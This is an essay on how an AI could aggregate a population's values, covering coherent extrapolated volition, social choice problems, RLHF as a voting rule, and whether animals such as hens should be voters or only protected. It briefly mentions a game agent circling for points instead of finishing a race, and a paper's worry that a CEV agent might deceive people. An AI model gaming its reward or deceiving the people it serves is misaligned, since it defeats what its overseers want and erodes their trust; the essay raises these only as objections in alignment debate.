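# Moral patienthood and voice in an AI's value aggregation

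## How an AI could take its values from a population

Value aggregation means combining the values or wishes of many individuals into one set of values that an AI acts on. People mostly discuss it in relation to very capable AI, since a system powerful enough to reshape the world would impose its aims on everybody. Companies already do a modest form of it when they train chatbots on the judgments of many human raters. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide whose wishes to include and whose welfare the resulting values will protect, and these need not be the same individuals. For example, cows can suffer but have no views on how to program an AI, while people born in 2300 will presumably have views that nobody can ask for now.

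The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in 2004. Under CEV, the AI would do roughly what existing humans would agree on if they knew more, had longer to think and understood themselves better.

### Why ask a population at all

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues against the alternative of having designers choose good values and write them in, because any such list will leave things out. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and a powerful AI that pursued ten stated principles would override whatever its programmers forgot. For example, it might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. He also denies that programmers have any special authority, writing that they "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone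 else." Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on a reference site, illustrates the point with ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence. They would have programmed it to value glorious death in battle, and today's programmers have no guarantee of choosing better.

Iason Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that even a designer who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone of it by evidence and reason, because reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about value. Building the theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose some people's values on the rest.

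Asking people what they want and then doing it also works badly. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that. Gabriel gives a software example from the racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, guessing that the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him.

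Inferring what people value from their choices instead of their statements solves only some of these problems. As Gabriel notes, people choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And people who have had little all their lives may have learned to want little. A designer could turn instead to what people would want if they were better informed and reasoned better. But Gabriel, drawing on Hume, warns that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including cruel ones. CEV changes more about a person than what they know, but whether it changes enough to answer Hume's objection is an open question.

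### Coherent extrapolated volition, step by step

In Arbital's simplest example, a friend asks you for orange juice, and you find lemonade but no orange juice in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew what was there. To work this out, you add that information to your model of your friend's mind and predict what the better-informed friend would choose. Yudkowsky calls the result an extrapolated volition.

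CEV does the same for a whole population, on much harder questions. The AI starts by modelling each individual in the extrapolation base, the set of individuals whose volitions it will extrapolate and combine. Yudkowsky imagines that the AI might have a complete readout of each person's brain state or, failing that, an approximate model.

It then alters the models to estimate what people would want if they "knew more" and "thought faster", with more facts and arguments and more time to weigh them, and if they were more like the people they wish they were. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He also sincerely hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the extrapolation follows that hope, the resulting Fred is horrified by his earlier plan. Finally, the models influence one another, as if people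 "had grown up farther together", because people don't form their values in isolation.

Some extrapolated wishes deserve more trust than others, so Yudkowsky wants the AI to track how unpredictable each one is (spread), how much it contradicts itself (muddle), and how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are today (distance).

Next the AI compares people's extrapolated wishes and acts only where they agree strongly and clearly, without strong opposition. Arbital's example is that nearly all humans might, on reflection, want not to be turned into paperclips, but never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. The AI should need less agreement to block an outcome than to steer everyone towards one. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky was already reconsidering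 some of these rules before he finished the essay. He came to think of CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that would first work out what procedure people want to replace it with.

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that a project should first build a "Task AGI", a general system that carries out some limited job, and leave coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for a second system, once people have had time to agree on it. An open-ended mission is harder to make safe than a bounded one, and even phrases such as "know more" are complicated and value-laden to specify. Getting all of it right at the first attempt seems improbable.

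### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers cannot use CEV to stay out of ethics, even if they build only the procedure and humanity supplies the values. Society has many aggregate views, and which one the AI finds depends on three choices the designer makes.

Standing is the choice of whose values count. Robots already manage livestock in some places. If they learn their values only from humans, they may continue or worsen the mistreatment of farm animals. They may treat the animals better if they also learn from the livestock, and in the extreme case may conclude that they should free the animals.

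Measurement is the choice of how to find out what someone's values are. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learns from her behaviour will speed, while one that asks her how she ought to drive will save fuel. Either way of driving could reflect her true view. Extrapolation, which estimates what people would value after further reflection, is another way of measuring, and Baum doubts that it always improves on the values people start with. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, reasoned carefully to the conclusion that humans should stop having children and die out, a view few people hold before they study moral philosophy.

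Aggregation is the choice of how to combine the results. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox, and the winner depends on the rule used to break it.

Baum argues that the designers cannot leave these choices to the AI as well. A process of collective choice can consider who should belong to it, but somebody must first decide who participates and how to count them. Democracies face the same problem in deciding who gets to vote on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

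Yudkowsky had planned for something like this. He would start from the humans alive today and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees on the next round. But the chimpanzees take no part in that decision, so the plan illustrates Baum's point more than it answers it, and Yudkowsky grants that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The starting group would matter less if every reasonable starting group ended up with the same final membership. Yudkowsky considers whether starting procedures in general might all converge or might settle at different endpoints, each acceptable by its own standards. Membership could diverge in this way, because humans indifferent to chimpanzees would keep them out, while a group that already included chimpanzees would be much less likely to expel them.

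Baum's argument shows that someone must decide at the outset who has standing, but not who should have it. It is not an objection to aggregation in particular, since a designer who programs an AI to "maximise welfare" must also decide whether to include the welfare of future generations or of the AI itself.

### Adding wishes up, or bargaining over them

Call each member of the extrapolation base a voter, though nobody fills in a ballot. The simplest way to combine voters' wishes is a weighted sum. For each option x, the AI estimates how much each voter wants it, multiplies that by the voter's weight, and adds up:

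score(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here u is the strength of a voter's wish and w is the weight given to that voter. The AI picks the option with the highest score. Even when all voters have equal weight, strong wishes affect the result more than weak ones. Yudkowsky wants CEV to allow for this: a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a muddled, minor one held by 60%. If 60 out of 100 voters want something with strength 1 and 10 oppose it with strength 11, the opponents win by 110 to 60.

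The arithmetic depends on one person's strength 11 meaning the same as another's, and it is hard to say what would show that it does. Baum adds that many people hold some values sacred and refuse to trade them at all. If one person would never permit heavy pollution and another would never permit limits on driving, the AI may face infinite strengths on both sides, and capping them would misrepresent both people.

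A plain sum also doesn't reflect how satisfaction is spread. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option worth 2 to everyone with an option worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, which gives the same sum. Multiplying the values instead, a rule known as Nash welfare, favors the even option. With two people, it scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the uneven option scores 3 × 1 = 3.

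The other main method is a bargaining "parliament". The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it for someone torn between several moral theories, with delegates representing each theory in an imaginary assembly. Applied to a population, it gives each voter's extrapolated volition a delegate with limited influence. A delegate who cares above all about keeping a river undammed, and hardly at all about a new opera house, can give way on the opera house in exchange for support on the river from a delegate with the opposite priorities. Strength of feeling still affects where delegates use their influence, but because the total is fixed, a voter cannot gain power over everything just by wanting everything intensely.

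The deal the delegates reach depends on what happens if they fail to agree. In Bostrom's version, each delegate then has a random chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg objected that this baseline gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt others, and Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. Suppose 1% of voters want a hell for everyone else, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and any other dictator would choose heaven for all. The random draw is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary voter, slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99% would give up nearly everything to avoid the draw. Someone therefore also has to choose a good fallback before the bargaining starts.

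### What recent work adds

Recent work finds that ordinary training already involves these choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of chatbot answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to score well on that model. Halpern and colleagues argue that when raters really disagree, the reward model combines their preferences as a voting rule would, rather than estimating a shared opinion. Under idealised conditions, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This tends to favour answers that few people mind over answers that a narrower majority loves.

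The problem can be worse under realistic conditions, where a reward model has to score all answers with one limited set of parameters. Such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. The result proves that such cases exist but does not show how common they are. It is also impossible to distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one with strong feelings on each side using only one comparison per rater. Two comparisons per rater can be enough, under some structural assumptions. Halpern and colleagues also describe systems that train several reward models for different parts of the population and keep the disagreement instead of averaging it away.

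*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a "hidden ballot" in the training objective. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) conclude, much as Seth Baum does, that combining people's views moves the designer's moral choices elsewhere, often out of sight, rather than replacing them.

Other recent papers object to CEV itself. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticises the assumption that something true and coherent lies beneath human disagreement, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) also avoids assuming that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint. A partial reply on Arbital is that the AI should leave alone whatever people do not agree on. This keeps CEV from imposing a false consensus, but it also means that CEV does little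 where people agree on little. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", so a CEV agent would deceive people if idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception. The paper argues instead for fixed constraints, including honesty, that no extrapolated wish can override.

Coherent extrapolated volition extrapolates the wishes of all humans alive when the AI runs it, including infants and uncontacted tribes. Yudkowsky leaves animals out, partly because he expects people's extrapolated wishes to protect them if they should be protected. A superintelligence that acted on the result would still determine how animals, any minds that run on computers, and everyone born later could live. In 2004 he estimated that six billion people were alive and that "trillions or quadrillions or octillions" of future lives were at stake.

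## The difference between being protected and having a say

A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters morally for its own sake, so others have a reason to help it even when nobody else would benefit. A voter is a member of the extrapolation base, which means the AI gives some weight to its own extrapolated wishes. A non-voter is a moral patient outside the extrapolation base. Which beings are voters depends only on how designers set up the AI, but designers can be wrong about which beings are moral patients, because that depends on what the beings are like and on what morality requires. The political philosopher Martha Nussbaum similarly distinguishes "by whom" a society's basic principles are designed from "for whom" they are designed.

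### Four cases

An ordinary adult human is a moral patient and, under CEV, also a voter. She can suffer, and she has wishes that an AI could extrapolate.

A hen is a moral patient if she can feel pain, but coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) gives her no vote. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* treats sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, as enough to make a being a moral patient, and points to strong evidence that vertebrates are sentient. It also proposes giving all sentient beings a vote by adding them to the extrapolation base, the group whose volitions CEV extrapolates. The hen would need that change to get a vote, since being a moral patient doesn't already place her in the base.

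A program that runs a fleet of delivery vans could keep a model of the roads, make plans, and change them when a bridge closes, all without feeling anything. Designers could make it a voter by estimating what it would pursue if it had better information and adding the result to the weighted sum. Yet failing to deliver the parcels is arguably not bad for a program that feels nothing. Feinberg (1974) makes the same point in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* about a car, which needs fuel to run, though "it is no tragedy for it if it runs out."

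People disagree about this case. Feinberg builds interests out of desires and aims, which he thinks require something like belief, and he denies that trees have interests because they have no conscious wants. The delivery program has something like beliefs but no consciousness, so it's unclear whether it has interests on his account. Someone who thinks that goals are enough could argue that most of us would respect a stranger's considered wishes even if we could make the stranger happier by ignoring them. Fulfilling wishes therefore seems to matter apart from pleasant feelings, and it's not obvious why it should stop mattering when there are no feelings. One reply is that the stranger's wishes matter because they belong to someone who can feel, even if that person never feels their fulfilment. Anyone who rejects that reply should put the program in the same class as the adult human.

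The dead are a non-machine example of wishes without welfare. Feinberg says that a dead person no longer has a "good", but that some of their interests survive, such as an interest in who inherits the house, and that a proxy can argue for those interests. An AI could extrapolate a dead woman's wishes from her letters and give them weight, even though it could no longer benefit her.

A rock is neither a moral patient nor a voter. Feinberg argues that a mere thing has no good of its own, however much people value it. The custodians of the Taj Mahal, for example, maintain it for the sake of the people who admire it. A rock also has no wishes to extrapolate, and as Baum notes, it has no brain to scan and hardly any behaviour to observe. Designers could still give the rock a vote, but someone else would have to decide how to cast it.

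### What counts as having a say

One way to test whether a being has a say is to change only its extrapolated wishes, hold everyone else's fixed, and see whether the AI's actions could change. A single human among billions passes this test, though her wishes will rarely change the result. Hens in a society of hen lovers fail it, even if they live very well.

The hens in that society are protected because voters care about them. Moret argues that under CEV, animals would count only in this way, and only as much as humans cared about them after ideal reflection. The Animals Voice's *Animal Nations* describes a similar arrangement in contract theories of morality. Young children cannot sign the contract, but their parents' feelings protect them. Pets and whales benefit from human affection in the same way, while animals that few people care about get little protection.

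Louis Schwartz argued that the law forbids cruelty to animals in order to spare the feelings of people who identify with a tortured dog or horse. Feinberg finds this artificial, because those people would insist that the protection belongs to the animals, and their feelings would be hard to explain if they didn't think animals deserved protection. He is probably right about why people want such laws, but even a law they pass entirely for the animals' sake lasts only as long as enough people support it.

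Legal standing is different again, being the right to bring or take part in a court case and so to enforce existing rules. Feinberg imagines an owner who leaves money in trust for an animal and a trustee who embezzles it. A human could sue in the animal's name and recover the money, but the animal would still have no influence over inheritance law. Standing in Baum's sense, by contrast, amounts to being a voter. He thinks it should, if anything, have lower requirements than legal standing, because a voter doesn't need to be able to function in a courtroom.

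Finally, a being may have a proxy. Feinberg distinguishes an agent who only passes on instructions from a trustee or lawyer who uses professional judgment on someone's behalf. A hen can't give instructions, so she can only have the second kind. She also can't choose the proxy, correct him, dismiss him or tell him to drop a claim. Feinberg grants all this but sees no logical obstacle to representing her. Courts impose lawyers on defendants who don't want them, and guardians act for small children who have never agreed to it.

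A proxy's ballot gives the hen some weight in the result, but the AI receives a human's judgment about her. If the proxy votes strictly according to an estimate of her welfare, the effect is the same as adding that estimate directly to the AI's objective. The effects differ when the proxy makes mistakes, trades her vote for something else or uses it for his own ends.

No country lets babies vote, but CEV would count their extrapolated wishes like anyone else's, even though they can't express a view. So the hen's inability to express one can't be the whole reason for leaving her out.

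### Two theories of rights

Philosophers of law have long disagreed about what a right does for its holder, and their dispute resembles the distinction between voters and patients. According to the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. For example, the owner of a computer can forbid you to touch it or let you use it, which makes the owner "a small scale sovereign", in H. L. A. Hart's phrase (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). According to the interest theory, a right exists to protect or promote its holder's interests, whether or not the holder controls anything.

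In Hart's example, X promises Y to look after Y's mother. The mother benefits, but Y holds the right, since Y can either hold X to the promise or release X from it. In an AI's value aggregation, hens could be in the mother's position. They would benefit from a protection that the voters, like Y, could cancel.

In a 1955 essay, Hart limited the natural right to freedom to "any adult human being capable of choice". According to Pomona College course notes on the essay, he thought it an "idle use" of the word to speak of the rights of animals or babies. He accepted that people have duties not to mistreat them, but thought that calling these duties "rights" added only confusion with cases where somebody has control.

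Feinberg reaches the opposite conclusion, that the beings who can hold rights are exactly those that have, or can have, interests. He argues that a right-holder must be something others can represent, which means speaking for its interests, and that it must be capable of benefiting. An animal with appetites and simple purposes meets both conditions. To show that animals actually have rights, Feinberg also needs the premise that people owe them decent treatment for their own sake. We can have duties regarding a building without owing the building anything, and if our duty to be kind to animals were like that, animals would be capable of holding rights but would not have any.

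Later interest theorists ask when an interest is strong enough to ground a right. On Joseph Raz's widely cited account, a being capable of having rights has one when, other things being equal, some aspect of its well-being is sufficient reason to place others under a duty. Cochrane (2007), in *Animal Rights and Animal Experiments*, uses this test to ask whether laboratory animals' interests in avoiding suffering and staying alive are enough to give them a right against experiments. Having an interest is not enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of your spouse's winning lottery ticket. You have a strong interest in the lottery paying out, but only your spouse has a right to the money.

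Neither theory fits ordinary speech completely. The interest theory has trouble explaining a judge's right to pass sentence, which hardly rests on the judge's own interests. The will theory implies that infants and comatose adults have no rights, not even a right against torture. It also rules out rights that their holders have no power to give up, such as the right not to be enslaved. Gopal Sreenivasan has combined the two theories, so that a right gives its holder as much control over another's duty as serves the holder's interests, which for an infant could be none. Feinberg may not belong wholly to either camp. Christopher Wellman accuses him of defending a will theory in one essay and an interest theory in another, though *Two Interpretations of Feinberg's Theory of Rights* (2005) offers a reading on which he is consistent.

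A voter is not quite a right-holder in Hart's sense, because one person among billions can't control anyone's duty alone. A designer doesn't have to settle the dispute to protect hens. Hart and Feinberg both accept duties not to mistreat animals, and an AI can follow a rule against mistreatment whether or not anyone calls it a right. But the will theory does raise the practical question of who can waive the rule. Suppose the AI guarantees everyone a minimum level of safety. A mountaineer might ask it to suspend the guarantee while she climbs. A hen can't make such a request, so her guarantee stays in place unless the designers let someone else lift it, in which case her safety depends on that person.

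### Estimating a hen's welfare and her wishes

To protect a hen directly, the AI needs to estimate how her life is going, whereas giving her a vote of her own requires estimating her extrapolated volition, or what she would want if she understood matters such as poultry farming. The first estimate is probably easier because it concerns the hen as she is, and nobody can observe a hen with that understanding. An observer can check whether the actual hen has broken bones or missing feathers, and whether she uses extra space when she gets it. Later observations can show that the estimate was wrong.

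It also isn't clear which changes would improve a hen's judgment and which would replace her with a different animal. An infant usually grows into an adult who can reason about what she wants, which gives the AI some idea of where the extrapolation should lead. Hens never develop that ability, so the AI has no similar guide for them. A vote also covers much more than the hen's own living conditions, and might require an opinion on space travel or on whether to let foxes hunt.

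Moret admits that "we currently have no idea" what a squirrel's extrapolated preferences would look like. He argues that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either, and that if an AI can model human minds in enough detail, it can probably model simpler ones. He adds that every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. This gives a hen's vote some definite content, but that part is close to an estimate of her welfare, and the rest would still depend on the extrapolation.

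Welfare estimates are uncertain too. Writing about how to infer animals' values, Baum points out that cows and frogs can't answer questionnaires, and that researchers who watch their behaviour or scan their brains must make sweeping assumptions because they don't know what it is like to be a cow or a frog. The same ignorance makes it hard to say how much pain matters to a hen compared with how much it matters to a human. But welfare estimates avoid the further guesswork of extrapolation.

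The delivery program's goal may instead be easier to identify than its welfare. Baum suggests that an AI's source code might reveal its ethical views, though the code could be large and complex. If the program's developers wrote its goal down explicitly, they could read it and still have no idea how to find out whether the program has any welfare. Goals are harder to read in neural networks, where they don't appear as a line of code.

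### The routes into the objective

A being's welfare or wishes could affect the AI's actions in several ways. Voters may care about the being. The designers may include a welfare term, which counts its welfare directly at a set weight, whatever the voters want. They may set a rights floor, which rules out any option that leaves the being below a stated minimum. Or they may give it a vote, based on its own extrapolated wishes or cast by a proxy. The AI can use more than one of these at once.

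With a weighted sum, the general formula is:

score(x) = [w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)] + [k₁h₁(x) + … + kₘhₘ(x)]

where the AI considers only options x for which hⱼ(x) ≥ fⱼ for every protected being j.

The first bracket is the earlier weighted sum of voters' wishes, and the second contains the welfare terms. A being's welfare under option x is h, and k is the weight the designers give it. k also converts welfare into the units used for wishes. The floor is f. The AI discards every option that breaks a floor, then picks the highest-scoring option left.

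A voter's concern for hens is already part of that voter's u, so it needs no separate term. Giving a hen a vote adds another w × u to the first bracket. If the designers set every k to zero and remove the floors, the formula goes back to the plain sum over voters, and hens without votes count only through voters' concern for them.

A small example with invented numbers lets us compare the routes. A community of 100 voters keeps 200 hens and must choose between intensive farming (A) and roomy farming (B). Moving from A to B lowers each voter's welfare by 2 units, perhaps because eggs become more expensive, and raises each hen's welfare from −3 to +1.

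| | Option A: intensive farming | Option B: roomy farming |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 100 voters, own interests only | 0 | −2 |
| Each of the 200 hens, welfare | −3 | +1 |

Ten of the voters also care about the hens. Each of these ten values one unit of any hen's welfare at 0.01 of a unit of their own. For them,

u(x) = own interests under x + 0.01 × total hen welfare under x

The other 90 voters give hen welfare no value, so their u is the figure in the table. Every voter has a weight of 1.

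The zero in the voters' row is only a starting point for measuring the change. On the hens' scale, zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the hen on balance, so intensive farming gives her a life worse than neutral. A weighted sum depends only on the size of each change, but a floor depends on the welfare level itself, and −3 is below a floor of zero while +1 is above it. The example also assumes that the same 200 hens live under either option. A real farm that gave each hen more room might well keep fewer.

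## Leaving the protection of non-voters to the voters

Suppose the designers leave the hens' protection entirely to the ten voters who care about them. Moving from intensive farming (A) to roomy farming (B) raises total hen welfare by 200 × 4 = 800 units. Each of the ten voters values this gain at 0.01 × 800 = 8 units, for a total of 80 in favor of B. But B also lowers each of the 100 voters' own welfare by 2 units, or 200 in all. A scores −60 and B scores −180, so A wins by 120 units.

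This calculation uses the voters' present wishes, whereas CEV would use their extrapolated ones. If all 100 voters came to care about hens as much as the ten do, their concern would add 800 units and B would win easily. Yudkowsky's case for extrapolating only humans starts from the idea that voters would change this way if they ought to.

### Extrapolation as a way of correcting mistakes

On Arbital, Yudkowsky asks why CEV shouldn't extrapolate all mammals. He replies that we could be wrong to think mammals matter much, and giving them votes might then permanently build into the AI a mistake we would have corrected after more thought. If we are right, and nearly everyone would agree after learning more and thinking longer, an AI following our extrapolated volitions would protect mammals and perhaps give them votes. He concludes that the designers should leave the decision to the extrapolation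 in either case.

Leaving the protection of mammals to human voters assumes that extrapolated humans would choose to protect them if that is right. Yudkowsky's theory of ethics makes this assumption nearly true by definition. He thinks that when someone asks what is right, they are asking what their own extrapolated volition would choose. If extrapolated humanity decides against mammals, in his view including them "wasn't right" in the first place. Anyone who thinks cruelty to hens would be wrong whatever people wanted will reject this theory.

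The theory has a gap even if its assumptions hold, because Yudkowsky expects some people's extrapolated volitions to differ. One of the ten hen lovers could therefore be right by her own idealised standards while the other ninety voters would, after extrapolation, be indifferent to hens. Being right would not help her hens, because the AI acts on the combined result.

Nobody can yet run the extrapolation to find out how many people would stay indifferent. Moret is pessimistic, partly because people tend to care most about those close and similar to them, and animals are more distant from us than other humans are. He also points to factory farming, in which humans cause immense suffering for the sake of taste. A defender of CEV can answer that people buy cheap meat out of habit and without looking closely at the farms, which are failings that extrapolation should remove. That is a fair answer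 to part of the evidence, but Hume's point about reason and ends suggests that someone could know everything about a hen's life and still not care.

People who are sympathetic to animals disagree about this too. The blog post *Moral Alignment* supports building AI to benefit all sentient beings. Its author had assumed that animals would "get brought along because humans care about them", but came to worry that an AI serving human goals might ignore farmed animals, shrimp and insects. In the comments, one reader expects humanity's CEV to give animals moral status, perhaps a lot. Another doubts that even idealised humans would agree with people who worry about shrimp.

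Yudkowsky's argument also depends on which mistakes would be permanent. A commenter on *Moral Alignment* saw no reason to make an irreversible decision about the place of animals now, since a superintelligence running CEV could work it out later. The reply was that this might be too late, because animals could then be included only if humanity's extrapolated volition chose to admit them. So if humans got the question wrong under a humans-only base, only humans could revisit it.

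The two mistakes also differ in their consequences, since humans give up some resources for nothing if the AI protects mammals that turn out not to matter, while mammals that do matter may suffer for as long as the AI is in charge if it neglects them. Moret argues that a non-negligible chance that a being is sentient is enough reason to include it, because some chance of harm is worse than none. He adds the condition "all else equal", which matters here because protecting a being usually requires someone to give something up. Uncertainty about hens is a good reason to give their possible suffering some weight, but it doesn't settle how much weight, or whether to give it through votes.

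Yudkowsky also worries that extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes. They might outvote humans and choose a world in which they become "God-Emperors" and rule over other, suffering animals. This worry is a reason to deny animals votes, but not to leave out a welfare term or a rights floor, because neither of those uses the animals' wishes.

Yudkowsky admits that both arguments alone would equally justify extrapolating only the project's contributors. The contributors could say that including the rest of humanity might be wrong, and that if it is right, their own extrapolated volitions will choose to do it. They could add that other people's volitions might contain "some spectacular horror". Yudkowsky wants to include everyone alive, so he needs another reason for stopping at humans, and he looks for it in fairness.

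### Spending your own share

Suppose a woman who loves animals asks the programmers to build in protection for them from the start, so that her extrapolated volition won't have to use any of its influence to protect them. Alice, who doesn't care about animals, objects. Yudkowsky says the programmers have no particular reason to listen to the animal lover rather than to Alice. They should give each an equal share of influence, and the animal lover can use some of hers to protect animals.

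Giving one share to each living human avoids having to judge between competing demands about whose preferences count. One commenter on *Moral Alignment* suggests that without such a rule, vegans would want animals' preferences included, some religious people would want God's preferences to count infinitely, and others would speak for trees, the Earth or their dead ancestors. If each group refused to join until it got its way, they would never agree on anything, and the most powerful people would probably decide.

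But the programmers would still be taking a position on animals. The woman's wish is an external preference, one about how someone else's life goes. Making her pay for it is fair if the wish is like wanting to keep a river undammed when other voters have different plans for the river. But if hens have claims of their own, she is paying to stop other people from committing a wrong. We wouldn't normally ask someone who objects to assault to spend her share of the public budget on protecting the victim.

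Moret similarly objects that Yudkowsky's fairness covers only humans, although the AI's decisions will affect animals too. Moret also notes that Yudkowsky must think membership of the base changes what the AI does, or it wouldn't matter so much whom to leave out. Animals who are left out can therefore expect less consideration than they would get as members.

### When a minority can stop cruelty

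Yudkowsky doubts that most people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence existed, so even a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. In his view, vegans and animal-rights activists don't need to seize control of CEV to make it protect animals.

In the hen example, he would be right if each of the 100 voters lost less than 0.8 units under B, because the ten voters' concern is worth 80 units in total. If the AI found a way to give hens more room that took only 0.5 units from each voter, the total loss would fall to 50 and B would win by 30. If each voter still lost 2 units, B would win only if at least 26 of the 100 cared about hens as much as the ten do.

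Bargaining could also help the ten. After paying their own costs, each of them is 6 units better off under B, or 60 units in total, while the other ninety lose 180 units in total. To win the ninety's agreement, the ten would have to give way on other matters that are worth at least three times as much to the ninety as to themselves. Such trades may exist, but at exactly three to one the ten would give up their whole gain from B.

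The ninety voters want cheap eggs, and the hens suffer as a result, though the voters don't want to hurt them. So even if Yudkowsky is right that few people would want cruelty for its own sake, many might still want things that cause suffering. A very capable AI could presumably make eggs without hens, and then the conflict might disappear.

Other conflicts could remain even in a much richer world. According to a comment on Arbital, such a world would satisfy people who only want to live happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what happens in the world at large, and those preferences compete for resources. Moret suggests that people might want to spread life to other planets because they find nature beautiful, although the wild animals there could suffer a great deal. Opponents would then have to outweigh people who sincerely love nature and may care just as strongly.

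CEV's rule of leaving people alone where they disagree might not help the animals either. Arbital's example of such a disagreement was pizza toppings, some of which are meat. An AI that takes no side on toppings respects both vegetarians and people who order pepperoni, but it doesn't protect the pigs killed to make it.

### Russell's argument

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell reaches a similar conclusion without CEV. He proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. The machines start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. He defines preferences very broadly. If you could watch fully detailed films of two lives you might lead, your preference would be the life you would choose, and it could take in anything you care about. Russell says that such a machine is beneficial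 to humans "rather than to, say, cockroaches".

He thinks it is worth debating whether the machine should count animals' preferences too, but doubts that the answer will much affect the path forward for AI. Human preferences already include concern for animals' well-being. Counting the animals' own preferences as well would mean building machines that "care more about animals than humans do", which he thinks is hard to defend. He thinks much of the harm that humans do to animals and their environment comes from short-sighted decisions that are bad for humans too. A less short-sighted machine would help people choose better policies. If people later decide to give animals much more weight, probably at some sacrifice to themselves, the machines will adapt.

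Better foresight helps animals where their interests and ours coincide. It doesn't help the hens in the example, because B leaves the voters worse off even when the AI counts every consequence. Those hens need people to care more about them. Russell's machines would at least respond if that happened, without having to predict where human opinion will end up. But the hens would have to wait for that change, and it might never come.

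It is also unclear why a machine should not care more about animals than humans do. Russell is happy to start by counting all humans' preferences equally, and a machine that did so would care more about strangers than most of us do. Replying that strangers are humans, whose preferences count, would just restate the rule that only humans count. A better reply is that a particular group of humans would have to build in the extra concern for animals against the wishes of others, but this relies on the fairness argument and has the same difficulties.

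Russell does not rely only on the total of people's preferences when humans might be the victims. In *Human-Compatible AI*, an article for Noema Magazine, Gardels quotes him on someone whose religion requires killing you: "your right to life trumps their deeply held religious belief every time." In his book, Russell also allows that machines may need to treat differently those people who actively want others to suffer. A simple sum of preferences would usually protect you, but not every time, because enough believers could outweigh your strong preference to live. Protecting you every time requires a firm limit on what the sum can decide. An animal needs such a limit more than you do, because the sum doesn't include its wish to live at all.

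### Extrapolating only men, or one chief executive

Moret tests the reliance on voters by changing who the voters are. Suppose an AI company extrapolated only men's values, or only those of its own chief executive. After long reflection under ideal conditions, the men might want the AI to treat women as their equals, and the chief executive might want what is best for everybody. Moret thinks we should still reject both plans if we could extrapolate everyone's values, because there is a real chance that the men or the chief executive would not come to want this. Women would count only as far as the men cared about them. A commenter on *Moral Alignment* makes the same comparison with a CEV that includes only Americans, in the hope that they will care about foreigners.

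The arguments for a humans-only base would support a men-only base equally well. Men could say that extrapolation will correct any prejudice they have, and that those who care about women can use their own influence to protect them. They could even object that an AI that counted women directly would care more about women than men do. If these are bad arguments for excluding women, anyone who uses them to exclude animals has to explain why species makes a difference.

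Women and hens do differ in relevant ways. An AI could extrapolate a woman's wishes in the same way as a man's, but nobody knows what a hen's extrapolated wishes would be like. That might justify giving women votes and hens none, but it wouldn't justify ignoring the hens' welfare. Also, most people now accept that women matter as much as men, while thoughtful people disagree about how much a hen matters. A designer could reasonably give a hen less weight than a woman because of this disagreement, but it is harder to see how the disagreement could justify giving the hen no guaranteed weight.

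Moret believes that exclusion is more dangerous when those excluded belong to another species. He expects that any ordinary group of humans would, on reflection, care more about other humans than humanity would about animals. He then asks us to imagine a world in which men already treat women as we treat factory-farmed animals, making them suffer throughout their lives and killing almost all of them before adulthood. In that world we would have much less confidence in a CEV of men, and our own record with animals should lower our confidence in a CEV of humans in the same way. The comparison is persuasive because it assumes only that past behaviour tells us something about what people would want on reflection, not that extrapolated humans would be cruel.

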